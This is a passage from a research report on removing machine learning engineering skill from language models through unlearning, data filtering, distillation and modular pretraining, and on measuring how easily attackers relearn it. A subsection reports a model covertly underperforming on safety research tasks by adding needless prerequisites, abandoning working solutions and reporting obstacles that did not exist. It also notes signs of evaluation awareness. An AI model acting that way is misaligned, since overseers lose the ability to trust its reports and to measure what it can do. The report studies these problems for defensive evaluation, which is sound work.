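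MCU worked best when combined with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on V in Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning and again after retraining on T.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
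| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With all three techniques combined, the retrained model did only slightly better than guessing. It also kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring about 64% to 65% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 45% to 57% after RMU. This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, so Deeb and Roger's 88% figure no longer describes unlearning in general.

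It is less clear how far the improvement goes. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether clever prompts or compressing the model's weights would bring the knowledge back. The attacker in their main test also trains only on T, while someone who stole a capable model's weights could train on entire textbooks. Earlier defences against fine-tuning have not held up well. Deeb and Roger used their test on one meant to make relearning difficult and still recovered the information.

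These methods also need a forget set, and there is little text to put in one for experimental judgement. Code is also a problem for MCU, which derives its components from activations on the forget set, because general programming patterns would appear among the components of both the forget and retain domains.

### Missing skill and withheld effort

A model can also fail a test because it does not try. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of GPT-6 Astra that shows how misleading this can be. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers had seen the model add needless prerequisites to safety work, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that did not exist. For example, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that one researcher made no progress for days on a project about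 model sabotage, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both versions.

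Astra could do more of the work than the 10% result showed, and describing the same code differently was enough to bring out that ability. Someone who saw only the 10% might conclude that Astra lacked the skill to do better, and a developer that had just tried to unlearn engineering would probably attribute the drop to its unlearning procedure.

Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded cases in which the reasoning stated an intention to hold back covertly. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that the reasoning did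 not reveal. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers isolated the weight changes associated with one fine-tuning dataset and subtracted them from the finished model. Astra then did better on the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. This didn't establish what had caused the behaviour, but the subtraction didn't teach the model to code, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

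Deeb and Roger's test has a similar advantage over prompting. Training on correct answers to T rewards the model for answering, so a model that was only holding back would have to answer T while still withholding answers to V. Prompting is likely to become less informative as models improve. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

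### What a test for engineering skill would need

Deeb and Roger could not apply their method to every question in the original hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Some questions asked which inputs would make a piece of code return a certain value. Practising on a few of these would help a model with the others, so higher accuracy on V would not show that the model already knew the answers. Deeb and Roger removed these questions from the dataset and said their evaluation does not cover capabilities such as coding, where it is hard to construct T and V without this leakage.

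Machine learning engineering has the same difficulty. An engineer who learns to diagnose a learning rate that is too high also gets better at finding mislabelled data, because both require reading loss curves and isolating causes. The original test would still work for some parts of the skill, such as knowing the default settings of particular optimisers. For the rest, the developer would have to measure how much training on T teaches a model that never had the skill.

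That requires a control: a model of similar general ability, pretrained without machine learning text. The developer would train the control, the original model and the unlearned model on the same engineering tasks and test them on different ones. If O, U and C are the scores of the original, unlearned and control models after this training, the share of the original's advantage that survived unlearning is roughly

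(U − C) ÷ (O − C)

Suppose O is 70%, U is 60% and C is 45%. The ordinary recovery rate would be 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, which makes the unlearning look like an almost complete failure. Measured against the control, the surviving share is (60 − 45) ÷ (70 − 45), or 60%. The other 40% of O's advantage over C did not come back with this amount of training. A control for a frontier model would be very expensive, so developers would probably have to run the comparison on smaller models and hope the result carries over.

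The tasks would have to involve running code, because a model can pick the right optimiser in a multiple-choice question and still fail to get a network to train. A task could provide a broken training run and a fixed computing budget, and score the model on how well the repaired network performs. The held-out tasks should also need different repairs from those in the training set, and the control should do badly on them before training. Otherwise they would mostly measure general programming skill, which the alignment researcher is supposed to keep.

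The developer should try several ways of bringing the skill back and report the most successful. It should train the model on plain textbooks, worked solutions and code from permitted alignment experiments, using both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning at several learning rates. To detect whether the model is withholding effort, the developer should present the same tasks as safety work, as capabilities work and in neutral terms, and should use worked solutions that show a model using its full ability.

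The control's score would also show how much protection perfect removal could give. If a model that was never trained on machine learning material catches up after a few hundred worked examples, an attacker can get the skill easily whether or not the unlearning succeeded.

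## Relearning a subject that was filtered out before training

If a model has never read about a subject, fine-tuning must teach it the subject from scratch, because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. A test for engineering skill needs such a model as a control, and researchers have already built them for biology and medicine. Their estimates of how much text the teaching takes differ widely, partly because their experiments measured different things.

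### Filtering biology documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after deleting documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The first stage of their filter searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant. About 91.6% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and estimated the probability that each concerned the subject. This stage was meant to let through harmless text that mentions pathogens, such as a notice about covering coughs. The full procedure added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

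O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the terms and deleted every document they flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96%. Both versions tended to delete too much. On a test set of papers and web pages, the terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents they flagged were relevant.

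Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table gives accuracy before any fine-tuning. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
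| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The test with hidden options measures which of the four answers the model finds most probable without letting it compare them. Hiding the options matters because models can often guess well from the options alone. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

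### How much biology returned

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 expert-selected papers, including those used to write the benchmark's questions. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they ran the same attack on unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the subject to be forgotten.

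EleutherAI, which trained the models, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that every model's score rose. The filtered models still ended noticeably below the unfiltered one, whereas circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards. The comparison predates the stronger unlearning methods of 2026, such as MCU, so the gap may now be smaller.

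The two methods differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which contained none of the target papers. This quickly undid circuit breaking, which only suppresses knowledge, but left the scores of the filtered models unchanged because they had never learned the material. A developer that filtered out machine learning text would therefore have less reason to worry about unrelated fine-tuning reviving the skill, although the model could still learn it from its own research logs.

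The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle. Making the benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000, and text on genuinely dangerous biology would probably be harder to assemble. EleutherAI describes the result as resistance rather than robustness, and hopes it will be enough against people who lack data.

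*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model's weights, but its estimate of how hard it is to restore that knowledge does not carry over to machine learning engineering. Textbooks and working code are free online, so anyone who wants to restore engineering skill can easily get the data.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document wastes training data when only a few of its sentences concern the subject being removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology and other subjects.

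Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a tool that breaks down a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could spread to its neighbours so that the filter could catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. Running this tool on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

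The experiments used two methods to filter the labelled tokens. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Suppose the classifier labels only "amoxicillin" in "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin on Tuesday". The model can use the drug's name to predict the next words, but it isn't trained to predict the name itself. Removal replaces the name with a placeholder, so the model cannot see it. Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical terms from seeing them in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

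For the same loss of medical knowledge, both methods did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text as a category, and the removal model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered one. But small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If the same happened with machine learning, a developer could train an assistant to decline engineering questions as a whole, but would find it harder to train it to discuss interpretability while declining to discuss pretraining.

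### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model with token removal. To calculate it, they measured how badly the filtered model predicted medical text after training with an amount of computation C_f. They then used results from unfiltered models of several sizes to estimate the computation, C_u, with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally badly. The slowdown is

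C_f ÷ C_u

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned during pretraining, not how much compute recovery would take. An attacker would start from a finished model that already knows English, biology and much else, and train it only on medical text rather than repeat pretraining on filtered text. Treating the slowdown as the compute needed for recovery would imply that restoring engineering skill to a filtered model takes thousands of times as much compute as training the model did. The fine-tuning experiments show that it can take a tiny fraction of that.

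### The cost of relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers from the PubMed database until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

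Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test in *DETER* and reported the number of tokens. They also tried adding unlearning to pretraining. Every 50 steps, they used some of the deleted medical documents for a single step that trained the model to predict them worse. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering |
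|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

A hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of a novel, and each model had trained on about 20 billion tokens. Token removal increased the training needed to relearn the subject to only about 0.001% of pretraining. Suppression during pretraining was much stronger, with only a small loss in biology, but about 20 novels' worth of medical papers still overcame it.

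This result looks very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where training on 305 million tokens did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered one. The main reason is probably that the two results were measured differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning which drug treats which disease. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specialised questions, which require particular facts. Its models were also larger and its subject narrower.

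For engineering skill, the text measure would probably make recovery look too easy. A model could learn to write plausible training code after reading one book's worth of text and still be unable to work out why a training run failed. The question measure would probably make recovery look too hard, because an engineer can look up obscure facts. Neither study measured whether a model could do practical work in the subject.

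The experiments also give conflicting results on how model size affects recovery. The compute slowdown increases with size, which suggests that filtering works better on larger models. But Glarou and Jaggi found that recovery after document filtering took 0.13 million tokens for their smallest model and 0.10 million for their largest, although the largest had about nine times as many weights and nine times as much training data. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Suppression during pretraining did take more tokens to undo as models grew, rising from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so extrapolating any of these trends to a frontier model is risky.

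### Training the subject back in

A developer might want to restore the subject, for example to offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved users. Rathi and Radford argue that the developer would not have to train the second model from scratch. Most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so they expect that a developer could add the subject back reasonably efficiently, while an attacker would still find it quite expensive. They do not estimate what it would cost either one.

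In experiments that varied when filtering began, filtering was about ten times less effective if the first 40% of training used unfiltered text. This shows that filtering has to start early, but it does not directly show how much compute a developer would need to restore a subject at the end of training. The fine-tuning results are better evidence for that, and suggest that at least the first part of the recovery would take little compute.

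The developer's advantage over an attacker would also be smaller for engineering than for dangerous biology. A developer has the deleted documents, the original training setup and plenty of computing power. Someone who stole or downloaded the weights could replace most of the deleted documents with public ones, leaving computing power and expertise as the main obstacles.

If a filtered-out skill were easy to restore, Millidge's plan to teach alignment research after a safety check would be more practical. But filtering, like unlearning, would then do little to restrain the developer.

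### What an engineering filter would have to catch

Filtering out machine learning engineering first requires a definition of it. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in medical exams. They included virology, medical devices and neurology but left out epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. Developers filtering out engineering would similarly have to decide whether to include each of regression, numerical optimisation, GPU programming and reinforcement learning theory. An alignment researcher needs some knowledge of all four, and each also helps with training models.

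Papers are the easiest source to find because preprint servers sort them by subject. Separating engineering papers from alignment papers is harder, because alignment papers also often state which model the researchers fine-tuned, at what learning rate and for how long. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their list only if it was much more typical of hazardous papers than of general biology. An equivalent test would compare engineering papers with alignment papers, but terms such as "optimiser" and "learning rate" are common in both.

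Library documentation is also easy to identify, but code repositories are harder. A filter can find every file that loads PyTorch, but many of those files belong to projects in astronomy or translation and contain ordinary code worth keeping. It would also miss a training loop written with only a general numerical library. Token filtering could target just the lines that build or train a network. Masking the loss on those lines would still leave them in the model's context, and removing them would make the model learn programming from code with pieces missing. Nobody seems to have tested either method on a programming subject.

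Forum answers mix engineering with general advice. For example, someone who asks why their model's loss has become "not a number" may get an explanation of how computers round very large and very small values. That explanation helps with debugging a training run and with checking any statistical calculation.

Documents about other subjects can also contain stray passages about the filtered one. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's data contained no medical tokens. Machine learning probably turns up in as many unexpected places, such as the methods section of a biology paper or a company's account of how it built a spam filter. A few such passages can be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from short quotations in English documents.

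*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for filtering, and proposes a training method that confines a subject to a part of the model that can be deleted, even when many labels are missing. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering out more text, since a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from what remains. This works less well if the permitted subject is alignment research, because its literature is small and overlaps heavily with the text the filter targets.

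Even accurate labels identify text about a subject, which may not be the text that builds the ability. Rathi and Radford warn that their classifier could miss some influential passages. For example, an engineer's account of tracing an intermittent database fault can teach much of what someone needs to debug a neural network without mentioning one. Rathi and Radford also warn that more capable models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. This concern has grown because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these experiments.

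### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering has failed for some kinds of behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small subset of documents, such as scientific or engineering facts. They suggest it does not work on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, because a model can show these without exact information.

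They tested the idea on two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour. This supports the distinction, but a test on two small models is not enough to establish it.

The facts of machine learning engineering fit that description of knowledge well, and a model is unlikely to guess them. Filtering should remove most of these facts, although they are also the easiest part of the skill to look up.

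Procedures are precise but less confined to particular documents. The steps of a training loop appear in tutorials, student projects and scientific code. A filter could probably make a model slower and less reliable at writing a loop for training on thousands of processors, because few people write about that in detail. It would do much less to stop a model that programs well from writing a simple loop. It would affect debugging even less, since most of the method comes from general software development.

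Experimental judgement, like a tendency such as rudeness, is hard to filter out because it does not come from a small subset of documents. A model can learn from writing about medicine, psychology or physics to distrust a small gain. Some judgement depends on machine learning results, such as how performance changes as models grow. A filter could remove those results, but the model would still have the judgement of a good scientist from another field.

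### The filtering of hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The closest public case involving an engineering skill comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, and said it had removed material on hacking from the training data while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor.

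This effect is much smaller than in the biology and medicine experiments. General coding ability may be enough to rebuild most hacking skill. If so, filtering may not work well for machine learning engineering either, since that skill also depends heavily on code. But the effect may instead be small because Moonshot's filter missed a lot of hacking material. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes filtering in two later phases of training, so the model may have been trained on such material earlier.

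One of those phases was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot found vulnerability research in these tasks as well as in the text. A developer filtering out machine learning engineering would likewise have to remove any task in which the model trains, repairs or speeds up another model. If the developer then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant better at running alignment experiments, many of the tasks would give it practice in the skill the filter had kept out.

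## Distilled models and deletable modules

Data filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted one model to do alignment research without engineering skill, and a second model with that skill, would have to pay for two pretraining runs. Researchers have tried two cheaper ways to keep a skill out of a model's weights. Distillation trains a new network to copy an unlearned model's behaviour, and gradient routing confines a subject during pretraining to weights that the developer can later delete.

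### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to match those probabilities. Developers already do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested how much a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the oracle, so testing their outputs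 would have suggested that neither could use Korean.

When fine-tuned on Korean, the student that began from random weights learned the language about as slowly as the oracle, while the student that began as the bilingual model relearned it much faster. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This is probably because training changes the weights only as much as needed to make the outputs match. A network already trained on Korean can match an English-only model by blocking its Korean ability, which leaves that ability in the weights. A random network has no Korean ability to block, and the English-only model's outputs don't teach it any. So even if a network perfectly imitates a model that was never trained on a subject, that isn't evidence that the network's own knowledge of the subject has been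 removed.

A developer that had an oracle would use it, so Lee and colleagues next replaced it with an unlearned model. They tried gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on text from the forget domain. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because unlearning needs only a sample of text on the subject and distillation can use unlabelled text.

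The result depends on how well the skill is suppressed in the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning. A teacher that had supposedly unlearned engineering but could still write a decent training loop would pass that ability on to its student.

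The arithmetic test is encouraging because multiplication is a procedure that builds on addition, which the model keeps, and much of engineering also consists of procedures that build on skills the model keeps. But multiplication problems are easy to tell apart from addition problems, while the boundary of machine learning engineering is unclear.

### The compute cost of resistance

Training a student from random weights takes a large share of the computation of pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

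θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1 it is a fresh network. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The developer then distils until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it should keep.

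More damage takes longer to repair but makes the skill harder to relearn. In the Korean test, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repair. In the arithmetic test, the damage level α had to reach about 0.55 before it helped much. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and a much smaller share of the labelling.

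Results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a model Google had pretrained on ordinary data. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge scores fell by about 4.9%, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments. That may be right, but the strong results come only from very small models.

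A developer that already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run could, at little extra cost, first remove engineering skill from a copy of the large model. The distilled model could then serve as the alignment researcher. Anyone who stole it would have to teach it engineering again, but the developer would still have the original large model with its engineering skill intact.

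### Students that share the teacher's starting point

The student's random starting weights also matter because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count the letters in a phrase, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had this teacher answer unrelated instructions and discarded any answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 answers raised its letter-counting accuracy to 59.8%. Training on the original model's own answers brought no improvement.

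Another experiment tested a skill that the original model lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The student learned the skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, as is normal in distillation, rather than on the words the teacher produced.

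In earlier work on simpler traits, the transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students should be safe. The risk is greater if a developer takes a model without engineering skill and trains it on answers from a more skilled version of the same model. Some of the skill might transfer even if the developer deletes every answer about engineering.

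### Confining a subject to part of the network

Gradient routing is meant to keep a subject from spreading through the network by controlling which weights learn from which text. *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025, introduced a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process the information at each token. Before training, the developer reserves a few of these for the forget domain. In the main experiment the forget domain was biology, and it received one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer. Training then depends on the label of the text:

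- For text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, and the optimiser calculates how each weight should change. SGTM cancels the changes to all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights learn.
- For text labelled as another subject, SGTM switches the reserved weights off while the network makes its prediction. The other weights learn to work without them.
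- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM improves on filtering when some of the text to be forgotten is unlabelled. Once the labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too, an effect called absorption. One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter would have left all of the unlabelled Spanish in the training data. Leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

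For the relearning test, the researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, removed their knowledge of biology in several ways, and fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring sciences | 350 | 92 million |
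| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore took seven times as much relearning as RMU and about as much as filtering. Wikipedia's biology articles came to about 137 million tokens, so the attacker had to train on two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original dataset contained, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. These token counts are much larger than those in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, partly because each step here used 260,000 biology tokens, so the ratio between methods is more informative than the totals.

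SGTM also left the model slightly weaker overall, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers stopped training filtered models early, so that they were equally weak, and repeated the attack. The SGTM model still resisted the attack about as well as a model trained without the biology articles.

Deletion reduced performance more on neighbouring subjects than on general topics. SGTM's final model matched an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation on general topics, but 38% less on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Filtering out only biology was equivalent to 7% less computation on those subjects. A similar loss around engineering would affect subjects that an alignment researcher needs.

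Even with its reserved weights intact, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. A looser version of the masking reduced this shortfall to 30%, but it also left more biology knowledge in the model after deletion. A developer that wants to keep the skill for its own use may have to accept less complete removal.

### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came out of the company AE Studio in July 2026, in collaboration with Anthropic. It places small modules, one per subject, beside the main block of hidden units in every layer. The output of such a layer is

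h_out = core(h) + m₁ · E₁(h) + m₂ · E₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen during this training, but in the main experiments it was frozen only about half the time. Letting the core learn from some of the virology text improves the model's performance but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the developer deletes the module. The core always learns from general text, and a random module is also on about a fifth of the time so that the core works with or without modules.

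The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens of training data. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model with five filtered models, one trained on none of the four subjects and the other four on one subject each. They also trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

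The measure of success was the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. GRAM predicted a subject about as well as an ordinary model when that subject's module was on, and about as badly as a filtered model when it was off. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five.

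Roland and colleagues had earlier tried the method on children's stories, using topics such as alien encounters as stand-ins for dangerous subjects. The results followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

| Method | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
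| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio can be as high as 0.77 for a deleted topic because most of the words in a story about aliens could appear in any story, so a model can predict them without having read about aliens. Machine learning code is similar, because most of its lines would look familiar to any good programmer.

In the 800-million-weight models, the relearning attack used about half a million tokens from each deleted subject, roughly the length of five novels. The attacker could repeat this text up to 200 times, and Roland and colleagues recorded the best result. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, while the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. The researchers describe this attacker as limited and expect that one with more data could achieve partial recovery even in filtered models.

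Resistance grew with model size, but the attacker's half-million tokens stayed fixed while the training data grew, so the attack became relatively weaker. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. The experiments are good evidence that GRAM can replace filtering, but like filtering, it is weak when the missing text is easy to find.

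When the researchers removed half of the labels at random, GRAM did better than filtering, with a compute ratio on deleted subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. This matters for machine learning because it appears in many unexpected documents. Real labelling errors are not random, though. A filter is most likely to miss files that don't look like machine learning, and a module may absorb those files least well. A module could also absorb too much. Unlabelled code from alignment experiments resembles engineering code, so it might end up in the module that the developer deletes.

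A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model on filtered data and trained a low-rank adapter for each subject. The adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, whereas GRAM's modules combined well and gave 16 possible configurations. A developer that only wants to separate engineering needs one adapter, so interference would not matter, but it would still need good labels to filter the data.

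### The Lisp module

Lisp is a family of programming languages whose programs consist of nested lists in brackets. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent a niche or private body of code because it is rarer than mainstream languages. The Lisp module learned from 40 million tokens, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of other code. Deleting the module therefore removes a programming speciality but leaves general programming in place. Removing engineering skill would have to do the same, so Lisp is a better guide to it than virology is.

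The experiment shows that a developer can store much of what a model learns about one kind of code separately from the rest. Switching the module on brought Lisp prediction up to about the level of an ordinary model, and switching it off did not harm performance on general text. Roland and colleagues report relearning as an average over the deleted subjects, so it is unclear whether the model relearned Lisp faster than virology. It might well have, since the core had already learned so much about programming.

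These results all measure how well the models predict text. Much of what makes Lisp hard to predict is notation, such as the names of its functions and where the brackets go. A model could lose all of that and still know how to solve a programming problem, then write the solution in Python, or in Lisp with the help of a short manual. A model that predicts Lisp well may also be unable to write a program that runs. The experiment did not test whether the models could write or repair a Lisp program, and models this small would probably have done it badly even with the module on. It therefore does not show that a module can hold the ability to do a job.

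Lisp is also easier to separate than machine learning. It has its own syntax, and code collections sort files by language. Most machine learning code is in Python, which the core would have to keep. A module trained on PyTorch code would probably miss debugging and experimental judgement, as a filter would.

The method may suit a company's private training code better. The developer can label every file, and an outsider who obtained the core without the module could not find the same text elsewhere. This would protect knowledge of how one company runs its largest training jobs, but it would do little to protect what is in public textbooks, which a capable engineer could use to build other tools for the same purpose.

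Roland and colleagues think it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate an unwanted skill from wanted skills that overlap heavily with it. Anthropic expresses the same doubt about skills entangled with general knowledge. Machine learning engineering is probably one of these skills. Anthropic also says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Reattaching a module

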